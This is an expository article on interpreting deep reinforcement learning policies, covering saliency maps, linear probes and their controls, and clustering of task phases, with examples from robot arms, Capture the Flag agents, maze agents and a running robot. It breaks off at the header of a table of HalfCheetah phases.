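# Interpretable reinforcement learning policies: reading phase, situation and intention from trained networks, and building in expert guidelines

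## Why a trained policy is hard to read

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns to act by trial and error. The agent takes an action in some environment, receives a number that scores the result, and over many attempts shifts towards actions that bring higher scores. Researchers have used reinforcement learning to play Go and video games, to control robots and to drive cars. In deep reinforcement learning, the policy that picks the actions is a neural network. Such a network can be excellent at its task even when the people around it can't tell what it is doing or what will come next. Two lines of research try to solve this problem. One decodes the missing information from the network after training, and the other writes an expert's rules, phases and concepts into the policy before or during training.

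### A robot arm and its vocabulary

A robot arm above a tray has to reach for a cube, grasp it, move it to a box and place it inside. At each time step, a camera and joint sensors provide a description of the world, called the state $s$. The controller responds with an action $a$, the world moves to a new state, and the environment returns a reward $r$, a single number. The policy is the function from states to actions, written $\pi(a\mid s)$ when it gives a probability for each action.

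McInroe, Spurrier and colleagues (2021), in *Analyzing the Hidden Activations of Deep Policy Networks*, used a simulation of the first half of this job, lifting an object out of a tray. In their simple setup, the state is an image from a fixed camera. There are seven actions: stay put, or shift the gripper by 0.005 in either direction along the x, y or z axis. The simulator repeats each chosen action 25 times, and an episode lasts 40 choices. The reward is a small negative number that approaches zero as the gripper nears the object, plus a large positive one for success.

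The agent's goal is to maximise the return, which is the sum of rewards from now on:

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

The discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward of 100 for placing the cube thirty steps from now adds about 74 to the current return. The value of a state, $V(s)$, is the average return from that state if the agent keeps following its policy, and $Q(s,a)$ is the average return if it takes action $a$ first and follows the policy afterwards. A state with the cube in the gripper should have a higher value than one with the cube on the floor.

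Training means changing the network's weights, the adjustable numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. There are several ways to do this. One large family follows the policy gradient, which Qing, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *A Survey on Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, write as

$$\nabla_\phi J = \mathbb{E}\left[\nabla_\phi \log \pi_\phi(a\mid s)\; Q^{\pi}(s,a)\right]$$

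where $\phi$ stands for the weights and $J$ for the expected return. In words: for each action the agent tried, work out which change of weights would make that action more likely in that state, and move the weights that way in proportion to how well things went afterwards. Many methods subtract $V(s)$ from $Q(s,a)$ first, so that actions which beat expectations become more likely and disappointing ones less likely. McInroe and colleagues ran this kind of loop for roughly a million steps per agent. What comes out is a large set of weights that tends to produce high returns.

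### What a person would ask about the arm

Now pause the arm partway through a rollout (one recorded run of the policy) with its fingers open just above the cube. Someone standing next to it might reasonably want to know:

- Which phase is this? A phase is a stretch of the task with its own sub-goal, here reach, grasp, transport or place.
- What does the policy take the situation to be? The situation is whatever facts about the present moment matter for the decision, such as whether the cube is within reach or already touching the fingers.
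- What is the intended action, meaning the next step or steps if nothing disturbs the arm?

The pose doesn't settle any of these. Open fingers above a cube could mean that the gripper is finishing a reach or that it has just released the cube. Failures are even harder to interpret. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (Ahmed, Nag and colleagues, 2026) describes a gripper that closes short of a bowl. A spectator can see the miss, but not whether the policy misjudged where the bowl was or gave the closing command too early. The two faults need different repairs.

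### Why the answers are not lying on the surface

Part of the difficulty comes from how rewards are designed. Sutton and Barto's *Reinforcement Learning*, the field's standard textbook, advises that a goal should specify what to achieve and leave open how to achieve it. The gripper reward above mostly follows that advice. One term rewards closeness, which encourages reaching, but the only other term rewards success, and neither specifically rewards the grasp. If scooping the cube up against the wall of the tray earns as much reward as a clean grasp, training won't favor the grasp, and the policy may not go through the phases a person has in mind.

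Training also doesn't label the network's activations, the numbers it computes internally for a given input. The training loop changes the weights based only on the return. Some combination of activations may well track "cube in hand", because a policy that acts differently before and after the grasp needs to distinguish the two, but training doesn't put that information in a known place.

Looking for a single unit that tracks a given concept mostly fails. Ahmed and colleagues tested the units of OpenVLA, a large robot policy, against a list of concepts about the gripper, the objects and the coming movement. To match a unit to a concept, they required the concept to be true at least 90% of the time the unit fired, including on episodes they hadn't used to find the match. No unit met this standard for any concept. In two other robot policies, some single coordinates in the component that produces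 the movements did follow particular motions, but the robot's state was spread across many coordinates there too.

Their explanation is superposition, in which the network represents more quantities than a layer has coordinates, so each coordinate carries pieces of several quantities. That may be right, but units that respond to several unrelated things don't prove it, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review of the idea, gives a counterexample. Even if a layer has enough dimensions to give each quantity its own perpendicular direction, every unit will respond to a mixture if those directions are rotated relative to the units. The review treats units that respond to combinations of task variables as a separate case. A unit that fires only when the gripper is closed *and* the cube is over the box would look muddled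 to anyone testing one variable at a time, yet its meaning is specific. In all these cases, someone trying to read a policy has similar reason to look at many units together.

A policy's outputs are of limited help in reading it, because the same output can occur in different phases of a task. A robot policy outputs torques or small displacements, and a game-playing policy outputs button presses. In the seven-action table above, "down by 0.005" is the same output whether the arm is descending to pick the cube up or to put it in the box. The two cases differ in the steps before and after, since a phase such as "transporting" describes a run of steps rather than a single one. This also distinguishes a policy from an image classifier, which is finished once it has mapped one picture to one label.

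### An early look inside: *How Do You Act?*

If single units and single steps are the wrong scale, the obvious alternative is to study a whole layer over a whole episode. Meyes, Schneider and Meisen (2020) did this in *How Do You Act?*, using methods from neuroscience. They trained a network with two hidden layers, of 400 and 300 units, on each of three small control tasks. These were swinging up a pole on a moving cart and balancing it, swinging up a pendulum without a cart, and balancing a pole on a cart without a swing-up. They then clamped blocks of neighbouring units to zero, a procedure called ablation, and compared the damaged networks with the intact ones.

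In the healthy network for the cart-and-pole swing-up, each unit's activation correlated only weakly with the action over an episode. Silencing units 100 to 119 of the first layer made the agent fail, and the remaining units' correlations with the action became stronger. On this task, then, a clear link between single units and the action was a sign of damage. On the pendulum task, however, returns were higher where the correlations were high and varied, so these results don't give a general rule for what healthy units look like.

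The layer as a whole was more informative. Meyes and colleagues plotted all of a layer's activations at each of 1,000 time steps as a point in the plane, using UMAP, a technique designed to keep neighbouring points close together when reducing high-dimensional data to fewer dimensions. For the healthy swing-up agent, the points formed a path that a person could match to the task. One stretch corresponded to the swing-up. When the cart reached the end of its rail and had to brake the pole's momentum, the path jumped to a separate stretch. During balancing, the activations alternated between two tracks, one for each direction of cart movement. The tracks merged while the pole stood almost still and split again when it began to tip. In a damaged network that kept dropping the pole, the path drifted away from the healthy one early on and the two balancing tracks never formed. In another, where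 the pole ended up spinning, the path formed a circle.

This is suggestive evidence that phases can be read from a network's activations, but it's weaker than it looks. The activations are computed from the state, which itself goes through stages, so almost any network should show some trace of the task. McInroe and colleagues projected their gripper network's hidden activations into three dimensions and found that states with similar rewards lay near each other. Networks with random weights showed similar structure when the input was a compact code from a separately trained image compressor, but not when it was raw pixels. The same may be true of an untrained cart-and-pole network, since its input is normally just a handful of positions and speeds. Meyes and colleagues didn't test this, because they compared healthy networks with damaged ones, not with untrained ones.

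The ablations are better evidence that the layer matters, but they don't quite show that the *trace* matters. Clamping units changes the movement, which changes the next state and then the activations. We would therefore expect a distorted path after any failure, whatever its cause.

The network Meyes and colleagues describe has no memory, unlike a recurrent network, which carries a hidden state from step to step, so identical inputs must give identical activations. Their proposal that the network's response to a state depends on when in the episode the state arrives therefore seems wrong as stated. They based it on the observation that very similar states could produce very different activations, but small differences in the pole's angle or speed probably switch the network from one track to the other. Meyes and colleagues themselves call the universality of their results strongly limited.

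### What heat maps leave out

The more popular way to inspect a policy has been the saliency map, a heat map over the input that marks which parts most affect the output. One method blurs a small patch of the image, measures how much the network's output changes, and repeats this across the image. Another uses the gradient of the output with respect to each pixel. For the robot arm, the result might be a bright patch over the cube.

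That patch alone does not show that the arm is going for the cube. In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) collected 46 claims about agents from 11 papers that used saliency maps as evidence. Forty of the claims went beyond describing what the map highlighted and offered an explanation of the agent's behaviour. Three had further experimental support.

Atrey and colleagues then ran their own tests on Atari games. In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks, and a well-known claim is that trained agents learn to dig a tunnel through the wall and aim the ball at it. Saliency maps do highlight the tunnel. Atrey and colleagues reasoned that if the agent had learned to aim at tunnels, the high saliency should follow the tunnel when it moves. They shifted the bricks sideways within the game itself, so the image was still a valid game screen. The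 saliency faded when the tunnel moved left and grew when it moved right, and moving the ball and paddle left as well did not restore the original pattern.

In their experiment with Amidar, a maze game, the displayed score was often as bright on the map as the player's character. The researchers changed the score in four ways, such as by freezing it or replacing it with random numbers. The agent's reward changed every time, typically because it died early, while the heat on the score stayed close to the original pattern. The map correctly showed that the score mattered, but not when the agent was about to fail because of it.

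A defender of saliency maps could fairly reply that the Breakout map was accurate, because the network does respond to a tunnel in that particular place, and that people overgeneralised from it. Atrey and colleagues criticise that inference more than the maps themselves. They recommend using the maps to find hypotheses and then testing those hypotheses by experiment. Their own experiments cover one training method and two games, so they don't show how often such readings are wrong in general.

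Practice has improved somewhat since. Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, complain that researchers still typically inspect a few isolated frames and then construct an explanation around them. They total the saliency on each object over a fixed set of inputs, follow the totals through training, compare them across controlled conditions and several saliency methods, and pair them with tests of behaviour. But nobody knows the network's true reasons, so a heat map still can't be checked against them. Maier, Bayer and Krauss (2026), in *A Differentiable Atari VCS*, respond by rebuilding the Atari console itself in a form that gradient-based explanation methods can work on. Every step of the console's computation is known, so the explanations these methods produce can be checked against it, though the console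 is not a trained policy.

Even a perfectly faithful map would leave the three questions about the arm mostly unanswered, because it shows where the input matters but not what the network has computed from it. The cube matters during reach, grasp, transport and place, so the map may well highlight it in all four phases.

### Decoding a finished network, or building the knowledge in

Three tools make a trained policy easier to read. A probe is a small model, often linear, that a researcher trains to predict a quantity such as "cube in hand" from the policy's activations. If it succeeds, the quantity is decodable, but the policy may not use it. An intervention is a deliberate change to the activations or the environment to test whether behaviour changes as predicted. The ablations and the shifted Breakout bricks are examples. A surrogate model is a simpler, readable model, such as a decision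 tree, that imitates the trained policy. Its fidelity is how closely its actions match the policy's, but even a high-fidelity surrogate may choose those actions in a different way.

All three belong to the first route, which decodes a finished network. The other route builds in readable parts from the start, for example by making the policy a set of rules or by basing its decisions on concepts that an expert has named. Surveys call the two routes post-hoc and intrinsic explanation. Both have a substantial literature. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) reviews 54 papers that learn a readable policy directly and 34 that fit a readable surrogate to an opaque one.

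The choice between decoding a trained network and building expert knowledge into it depends largely on what the designer can change. Decoding leaves the policy and its performance unchanged and works on networks that somebody else trained, but every reading is a hypothesis that needs checking. Building knowledge in gives the designer a known place to look, but it requires an expert who can state the phases or rules, and it can limit the agent's performance if the expert is wrong. If an ordinary network still converts the rules' output into motor commands, that network remains as hard to read as before.

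Much of the newest decoding work concerns vision-language-action models, large robot policies that take camera images and a written instruction ("put the cube in the box") and output movements. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *An Anatomy of Vision-Language-Action Models*, report that nearly all the leading ones build on a network already trained on pictures and text. Most then learn from recorded examples of images, instructions and actions, according to *Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotics* (2025), with reinforcement learning sometimes added afterwards to improve performance. *RL$^2$-VLA* (2026) writes the usual training objective as

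$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\left[\log \pi_\theta(a_{t:t+H}\mid o_t, \ell_t)\right]$$

which means: adjust the weights $\theta$ so that the short run of actions the demonstrator took, $a_{t:t+H}$, becomes as probable as possible given the observation $o_t$ and the instruction $\ell_t$. There is no reward in it.

Most of the reasons for opacity also apply to policies that learn from demonstrations. Nobody labels the activations, units still mix quantities, and the outputs are still movements. But demonstrations show how to do the task, which a reward does not. A person who guides an arm through reach, grasp, transport and place puts those phases into the data, so a network trained to copy the person should be more likely to track them than one trained only to maximize return. A phase that a probe reads easily from an imitating policy may therefore be harder to find, or missing, in a policy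 that learned from reward alone.

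## Reading the current phase and situation with probes

A researcher can test whether a policy tracks the phase of its task by training a probe to predict the phase from the policy's activations and measuring how often it is right. Fitting the probe is easy, and most of the work is in labeling the data, splitting it, and choosing the comparisons needed to interpret the score.

### Building a phase probe

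Someone first has to define the phases precisely enough for a program to label every time step. *A Phenomenology of Neural Geometry in Vision-Language-Action Models* (October 2026), a study of a robot policy called MolmoBot, shows how many decisions this takes. The reach phase ends four steps before the policy's first closing command. The grasp phase follows and includes failed attempts and retries, lasting until the gripper has closed for the last time and lifted the object by 3 mm. Transport then lasts until the place phase, which begins with the object's last unbroken descent of at least 1 cm before its release and runs to the end of the episode. A simulator supplies all these facts exactly. For recordings from real robots, the researchers had only the measured gripper position, so "transport" there means that the gripper stays closed. The boundaries are partly arbitrary, and a probe's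 mistakes may well cluster around them.

The next step is to run the policy and save the activations and label at each timestep. These data only cover states that the policy visits. *When Does Reward Teach State?* (2026), which probes policies trained by reinforcement learning, points out that a high probe score may therefore be partly due to the agent keeping to a few easily recognised states. It addresses this with a second probe on data from random play. A robot arm moving at random would almost never pick anything up, so for the cube task it makes more sense to vary the starting positions and disturb some of the rollouts.

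The data must then be split into a training set and a test set, which is the easiest step to get wrong because neighbouring frames are nearly identical. If a random quarter of all frames goes into the test set, about 94% of the test frames ($1 - 0.25^2$) will have at least one immediate neighbour in the training set, and the probe can score well by memorising episodes. Each episode should therefore go entirely into one set or the other. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) similarly uses separate sets of game levels to train and test its probes for future moves. The MolmoBot researchers held out entire simulated houses, which was sensible because the largest direction of variation in MolmoBot's image-processing component, accounting for 78% of the variance, tracked the scene and not the phase.

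Researchers usually choose which layer to probe by fitting one probe per layer and comparing the results. Picking the best of 36 layers by its test score makes that score slightly too high, and choosing the layer on a separate set of validation episodes avoids this. In a recurrent policy, the hidden state is the obvious place to look for information that the current observation doesn't contain.

The classifier itself is short. If $h$ is the vector of activations at one step, the probe gives phase $k$ the probability

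$$p(k\mid h)=\frac{\exp(w_k^\top h+b_k)}{\sum_{j=1}^{4}\exp(w_j^\top h+b_j)}$$

with one weight vector $w_k$ and one offset $b_k$ for each of the four phases. Training adjusts these to minimise the average of $-\log p(\text{true phase}\mid h)$, usually with a penalty on large weights, while the policy's own weights stay fixed. The MolmoBot study used a close relative, linear discriminant analysis (LDA), which computes the weights directly. It takes the mean activation $\mu_k$ of each phase, the covariance $\Sigma$ within phases and each phase's share of the data $\pi_k$, and sets

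$$w_k=\Sigma^{-1}\mu_k,\qquad b_k=-\tfrac12\,\mu_k^\top\Sigma^{-1}\mu_k+\log\pi_k.$$

Either way, the probe's answer is the phase with the highest score, and the boundaries between phases are flat.

A more powerful probe, such as a small neural network, could compute the phase itself from activations that contain only the information needed to derive it, so its success would reveal little about the policy. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) compared linear probes with small neural networks on labelling parts of speech. Accuracy was similar, but the linear probes were worse at learning arbitrary labels, which makes their success better evidence of what the activations represent. Linear probes also have a drawback, which appears in the maze experiments below.

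### Scoring the probe

Plain accuracy is misleading when some phases last much longer than others. If reach fills 60% of the steps, a probe that ignores the activations and always predicts "reach" is 60% accurate. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracies within each of the four phases, so this probe gets 25%, the same as guessing. The last column of the table shows a made-up probe with a more realistic problem.

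| Phase | Share of steps | Correct if the answer is always "reach" | Correct for a mediocre probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach | 60% | 100% | 98% |
| Grasp | 10% | 0% | 40% |
| Transport | 20% | 0% | 90% |
| Place | 10% | 0% | 50% |
| **Accuracy** | | 60% | 86% |
| **Balanced accuracy** | | 25% | 70% |

This probe misses more than half of the grasp steps despite its 86% accuracy, and grasping may be the phase someone most wants to monitor.

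Two other scores appear in this literature. *When Does Reward Teach State?* reports "recovery",

$$\frac{\text{acc}-\text{maj}}{1-\text{maj}},$$

where acc is the probe's accuracy and maj is the accuracy of always giving the most common answer. Zero means no better than that baseline and one means perfect. For yes-or-no questions, many researchers use the AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the probability that a randomly chosen "yes" case gets a higher score from the probe than a randomly chosen "no" case, so 0.5 is chance. It doesn't depend on how common the "yes" cases are.

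### Controls: raw inputs, untrained networks and shuffled labels

A probe can beat chance by a wide margin without revealing anything about what the policy has learned, so its score should be compared with a stronger baseline.

One control is to fit the same probe to the policy's raw observations. If the phase is just as easy to read from the joint angles as from the activations, the network may only be passing its input along. This comparison is demanding when the input is a short list of positions, but much too lenient when the input is an image, because a linear probe can read hardly anything from pixels. Every network in a comparison should also have the same baseline. *Understanding the limits of latent world models* (2026) trains one control probe independently of all the networks under study, with the same probe architecture and the same split by episode.

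For image-based policies, an untrained copy of the network is a stricter baseline. It has the same architecture with random weights, and random layers can preserve much of their input. A probing result can disappear under this comparison. *Improving World Models using Deep Supervision with Linear Probes* (2025) examines networks that learn to predict how a game will unfold. With ordinary training, game features outside the training objective were no easier to decode than from an untrained network. They became easier to decode only when the researchers added a strong reward for linear decodability of other features.

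The remaining control keeps the activations and scrambles the labels. Hewitt and Liang gave each distinct word an arbitrary label, so a probe could succeed only by memorising, and defined selectivity as the probe's score on the real labels minus its score on the arbitrary ones. They found that probes on one layer of a trained language network labelled parts of speech about as accurately as probes on a random representation, but with much higher selectivity.

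High selectivity is not enough to show that a network encodes phase, although *Understanding AI from the Inside* takes it as a sign that the network encodes the property being probed. Reach always comes early in an episode and place always comes late, so a probe that had only found a trace of elapsed time would do well on the real labels and badly on scrambled ones. The control labels therefore need to keep the timing. *Refit the Probe* (2026) does this by moving whole label sequences from one episode to another. For phases, the borrowed labels would still run from reach to place at plausible times, but they would belong to a different rollout. In the paper's test on tracking whether a count is odd or even, the control probes scored between 0.498 and 0.502, where timing alone gives 0.5, and the real probes scored above 0.999. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions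 for Direct Answers* (2026), a study of language models, instead shuffles labels only among states at the same position in the sequence. Its real probes beat these controls by an average of 0.28 AUC in one model and 0.26 in another.

### Phase and contact in MolmoBot

MolmoBot is a vision-language-action model that learned from demonstrations, so what follows may not apply to policies trained with rewards. It has two parts with 36 layers each. A vision-language network processes the instruction and the images from two cameras, one fixed and one on the wrist. An action network takes in the robot's joint state, draws on the vision-language network at every layer, and produces the next 16 movements. The robot executes eight of them before the policy runs again.

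For phase, the researchers recorded 530 pick-and-place episodes in 181 simulated houses and fitted the LDA probe to the 63% of episodes that succeeded. At layer 24 of the action network, the probe reached a balanced accuracy of 0.92 in houses not used for fitting, where chance is 0.25. On the vision-language network, it reached 0.86 from the image positions and 0.87 from the other positions. The researchers also computed the action network's three largest directions of variation without using the phase labels, and the four phases formed visible clusters along them.

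This is strong evidence of decodability, but the only baseline given for phase is chance. The action network receives the joint state, and the labels depend heavily on when the gripper closes, so a probe given only the gripper's opening and height might separate reach from transport quite well. The lower figures from the vision-language network are in some ways more impressive, because that network works from images without joint readings.

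The researchers tested contact between gripper and object more thoroughly. A probe on layer 24 of the vision-language network decoded it with 91.3% accuracy, where always giving the more common answer would score 65%. This is a recovery of about 0.75, with an AUC of 0.954. But in normal rollouts contact happens at a predictable time, just after the gripper closes, so the probe could have been relying on timing. To check this, the researchers paused 123 episodes, held the arm still and moved the object in steps of 1 cm. In some cases they slid it into the open gripper before the policy would have touched it (early touches), and in others they pulled it out of a grasp (slips). The probe had not been trained on such states but still detected contact well above chance. Forcing the gripper closed during early touches didn't reduce detection, so the probe wasn't just responding to a closed gripper.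 The reverse test, with the gripper forced open during slips, supported the same conclusion at 75% of the poses, but it covered only 24 poses.

So MolmoBot's activations carry information about contact itself. It is less clear how much of this information the network computes and how much it reads directly from the images. Probes could decode contact from the wrist camera's image patches at the first layer, which suggests that contact is almost plainly visible there. At the positions that hold the written instruction, probes did similarly well only in the middle layers. The network apparently picks up contact from the wrist camera early and then spreads it to positions where other computations can use it.

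### When the arm seems to stop

The phase probe behaved differently under disturbance. MolmoBot normally sees the current frame and the frame from eight steps earlier. In the freezing test, the researchers gave it the current frame twice, so that nothing appeared to move. They did this at about 800 moments from some 120 episodes and compared each result with the one from the normal input at the same moment.

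During reach, freezing pushed the decoded phase towards grasp and raised the share of steps with a closed-gripper command by 43 percentage points. In the other phases, the decoded phase mostly stayed the same. The gripper commands didn't change during transport, but during place, just before the release, the share of steps with a closed-gripper command fell by 68 points.

MolmoBot receives no record of its previous actions, so it can't count steps or use a past grasp to identify the current phase. It has to infer the phase each time from the two frames and the joint state, and the freezing test shows that movement between the frames is one of its main cues. The researchers hypothesize that the arm stops in the demonstrations while the gripper opens or closes, so the policy learned to operate the gripper when the arm is still. This fits the results for reach and place. During transport, however,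 an arm that stops halfway to the box with a cube in its fingers does not drop it, so the policy must be combining the lack of movement with other cues in its input.

The probe's classification of a frozen reach as the grasp phase was wrong according to the labels, but the gripper was closing. Someone using the probe to monitor the robot would have received a correct warning that a pause, from a slow connection for example, was about to cause a premature grasp. The probe was less useful in the place phase. It still decoded "place" most often while the gripper commands flipped, because that label covers both lowering the object and releasing it. To show the moment of release, a probe needs labels that treat it as a separate phase.

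These results don't prove that the decoded phase drives the gripper, because the doubled frame might have changed both separately. Testing whether the policy uses the decoded phase requires editing the activations themselves, as the same researchers did for MolmoBot's wrist and gripper.

### Yes-or-no questions in Capture the Flag

Earlier work had already probed policies trained by reward. In *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning*, Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues (2018) at DeepMind trained agents to play Capture the Flag in a modified version of the video game Quake III Arena. Two teams try to carry each other's flag home, on a map that changes every game. The agents saw only the screen image and the game points, had a recurrent memory, and eventually beat strong human players.

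To find out what the hidden state contained, the researchers wrote 40 yes-or-no questions about the game, such as whether the agent has the flag or recently saw its teammate. They trained a separate probe for each question at each of five points in time, from 20 frames in the past to 20 frames in the future, for a total of 200 probes. Each probe was a logistic regression (the two-class version of the classifier above), weighted so that rare answers counted as much as common ones. The data were 4.5 million game situations, split by episode into three sets. The researchers used an untrained agent as a control.

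The best-known result comes from a probe for whether both flags are stray, meaning dropped away from their bases. A player usually can't see this and has to remember or infer it. The probe reached an AUC of 91% on the full agent and 70% on a simpler agent trained by self-play. The gap shows that the full agent's memory held more about the flags, but it doesn't compare a trained network with an untrained one, since both agents were trained. In probes at successive stages of training, information about the agent's own base appeared first, then the opponent's base and picking up the flag, and later tagging opponents and the teammate's situation.

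Some of this information ended up in single units, unlike in the robot policy Ahmed and colleagues examined. In *Capture the Flag*, Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues (2019) describe one unit that activates when the agent's flag is taken and another that activates when a teammate holds a flag. The 2018 paper counts a unit as selective if a single threshold on its activation can predict with more than 97% accuracy whether a condition holds. This standard is demanding for a condition that holds half of the time, but if a condition holds on only 2% of steps, always predicting "no" would be 98% accurate and would pass.

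The researchers said that an agent "had knowledge" of whatever a probe could decode accurately, though it is safer to call that information decodable. The general method came into wider use. *Long-Term Planning and Situational Awareness in OpenAI Five* (Raiman, Zhang and Wolski, 2019) starts from it as the existing way to assess what a trained agent represents about the current state of a game, before turning to its future.

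### Cues and rules in a maze

The Capture the Flag agents played a game in which almost everything is correlated with everything else. In *ALER*, Shchendrigin, Cherepanov and colleagues (2026) used mazes simple enough to list every fact that matters. The agent sees a left or right cue at the start of a corridor and must turn that way at the far end. Along the corridor it may cross "runes" that change the rule. One inverts the required turn, one cancels the next rune, and one repeats the previous rune. The agent learned by PPO, a common policy-gradient method, and has a recurrent state and a separate ten-slot memory.

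The task's design makes a separate raw-observation control unnecessary. The cue disappears after the first step, and nothing visible at the junction depends on it, so a probe on the current observation could do no better than chance. Any information about the cue that a probe decodes at the junction must come from memory.

The researchers fitted a linear probe to each of three trained agents, with 128 episodes per agent and whole episodes split 75/25. In mazes with only the inverting rune, the recurrent state gave the cue, the rule and the required turn perfectly. With all three runes in play, balanced accuracy at the junction was more uneven (chance is 0.5):

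| Quantity | Recurrent state | Slot memory |
|---|---|---|
| Initial cue | 0.98 | 0.85 |
| Whether the turn is inverted | 0.70 | 0.59 |
| Whether the next rune is cancelled | 0.64 | 0.47 |
| Required turn | 0.70 | 0.57 |

With only about 32 test episodes per agent, small differences here mean little. But the probe got the required turn right only 70% of the time, which is odd because the turn is the one thing the agent needs, and these agents had a success rate of 1.00 on 300 other episodes.

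Part of the explanation may be that the probe is linear. If $c=1$ means the cue was "right" and $i=1$ means the rule is inverted, the agent should turn right when exactly one of them is 1. A linear score $\alpha c+\beta i+b$ would have to be positive when $(c,i)$ is (1,0) or (0,1) and negative when it is (0,0) or (1,1). No weights can achieve this, because the scores in each pair add up to $\alpha+\beta+2b$. If the network stores the cue and the rule separately, a linear probe will fail to find the required turn, but the policy's nonlinear output layers can still combine the two. Poor performance by a linear probe is therefore weak evidence that information is missing.

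When the researchers fitted and tested the probes on successful episodes only, the score for the required turn rose from 0.70 to 0.87 in the recurrent state, and from 0.64 to 0.89 in the combined vector that feeds the policy's output. This improvement is hard to reconcile with the agent's perfect success rate, which should have left almost no failures to filter out. Shchendrigin and colleagues don't explain the discrepancy, so the improvement is best treated as tentative until someone does. If it holds up, the natural reading is that the agent had lost track of the rule on failed episodes, so the right answer wasn't there to decode. That would be useful because it would link the probe's score to the agent's performance.

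Their other experiment, a chain of corridors with a new cue in each, is cleaner. When the agent first saw a new cue, the cue's decodability from the slot memory rose from 0.52 to 0.99 in a single step. The *previous* corridor's cue also remained decodable from the recurrent state, at 0.99, though the agent no longer needed it. The researchers held the current cue fixed to rule out a correlation between the two cues, and shuffled labels gave 0.48. Information can evidently be decodable from an agent's state without having any bearing on its next decision.

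They also applied probes fitted in corridors of length 20, unchanged, to corridors of length 50. The probe for the current cue still scored 0.95. The probe for the previous cue fell to 0.52, no better than guessing, but one refitted at length 50 scored 0.98, so the information was still present in a different form. A monitor built on the original probe would have failed without warning, so such a monitor needs rechecking whenever episodes become longer or conditions otherwise change.

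## Finding phases when nobody has labelled them

A probe can only find phases that somebody has already defined. This is a small obstacle for an arm that moves cubes, because most people would divide the task into something like reach, grasp, transport and place. A running robot has no such obvious list, and an agent that plays a video game may divide the game in ways its designers never thought of. Clustering doesn't require phases to be defined in advance. A program groups similar time steps from recorded rollouts, and a person then looks at examples from each group and tries to name it.

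### From rollouts to a graph of phases

The first choice is whether to cluster the states the agent visits or the activations those states produce in the network. Zahavy, Baram and Mannor (2016) show why this matters in *Graying the black box*, using an agent that walks across a maze to a ball and then walks back. The two routes overlap, so clusters based on position mix "going" with "returning". Clustering separates the two journeys only when the researchers mirror the coordinates of every step after the agent reaches the ball. A robot arm that carries a cube back along the path of its reach would cause the same problem. Activations may separate such cases without this adjustment if the network has learned to treat them differently.

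Clustering algorithms work with distances, which depend on the units of each feature. If a state includes angles in radians and joint velocities that run into the tens, the velocities will dominate the distances unless the researcher rescales the features to a similar spread.

Most studies then reduce the data to fewer dimensions, often two, with UMAP or a similar technique, t-SNE. This makes clusters easier to compute and see, but it can change them. In *Discovering Behavioral Modes in Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies Using Trajectory Clustering*, Remman and Lekkas (2024) studied a policy that drives a weak car out of a valley by rocking back and forth. They recorded 64 activations per step from 100 starting points and clustered segments of the resulting paths. Clustering the activations directly gave 17 groups, some of which mixed accelerating left with accelerating right. After they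 reduced the activations to 13 dimensions, the same algorithm gave 42 groups.

Ward's method, a common clustering algorithm, starts with every point in its own cluster and repeatedly merges the two clusters whose merger adds least to the variance within clusters. The user has to choose when to stop, and the number of clusters that remain can vary widely. *Learning from the Test* (2026) used a similar procedure to group agents' trajectories from starting points that trigger failures. It found three or four patterns of behaviour for the valley car at all three stopping thresholds, but hundreds for Walker2D, a simulated walking robot, even at the coarsest threshold.

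The next step is to build a graph of transitions, which records how often each cluster follows each of the others. Last, a person looks at sample states and names the clusters, which is probably the least reliable step. Rishav, Nath and colleagues (2025), in *Behaviour Discovery and Attribution for Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, clustered short sequences of states and actions from three tasks. They describe the same cluster of a running robot's behaviour as running on the front legs in one place in the paper and on the hind legs in another. In the submarine game Seaquest, three of their ten clusters are named "exploration variety". They also tuned one setting to get clusters that people could interpret, so the interpretability of the final clusters is weak evidence that the agent's behaviour divides that way. It would be safer to have two people name the clusters separately and to check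 the names against facts from the simulator, such as which foot is touching the ground.

### Ten phases in a running robot

*Uncovering Latent Phase Structures and Branching Logic in Locomotion Policies* (Yasui, Matsuki and Sato, March 2026) applies this procedure to HalfCheetah, a simulated two-dimensional robot with one front leg and one back leg that learns to run. Yasui, Matsuki and Sato trained a policy with TD3, a standard reinforcement learning method for continuous actions. The policy receives 17 numbers (the body's height and tilt, the joint angles, and the velocities) and outputs six joint torques. It has two hidden layers of 256 units and no memory. It runs well, with an average return of about 9,668, close to the roughly 10,000 reported in the original TD3 paper.

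The researchers recorded five episodes of 1,000 steps, reduced the 5,000 states to two dimensions with UMAP, and applied Ward's method with every number of clusters from 2 to 20. To choose among the 19 results, they measured how predictable the next cluster is from the current one. Let $P_{ij}$ be the share of the steps in cluster $i$ whose next step is in cluster $j$, and $w_i$ the share of all steps that fall in cluster $i$. Then

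$$H_i=-\sum_j P_{ij}\log P_{ij},\qquad H_c=\sum_i w_i H_i.$$

$H_i$ is the transition entropy of cluster $i$, and $H_c$ is the average of $H_i$ over all clusters. A cluster that always leads to the same successor has an entropy of 0, and one with two equally likely successors has an entropy of $\log 2\approx 0.69$ nats. $H_c$ was lowest with ten clusters, which Yasui and colleagues treat as phases.

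Phase 5 shows how the sum works. It has 546 states, one of which ends an episode. Of the other 545 states, 276 lead to phase 0, 244 to phase 6, 22 to phase 1 and one to phase 2, while two stay in phase 5. The first three destinations contribute 0.345, 0.360 and 0.130, and the rest add 0.032, for a total of about 0.87 nats. Phase 7 is at the other extreme, with a score of about 0.03, because it leads to phase 8 in 250 of 251 cases.

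The table gives the same calculation for every phase. Its last column concerns a simplified model of the policy, explained below.

| Phase | What the robot is doing | Usual next phase | Entropy (nats) | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
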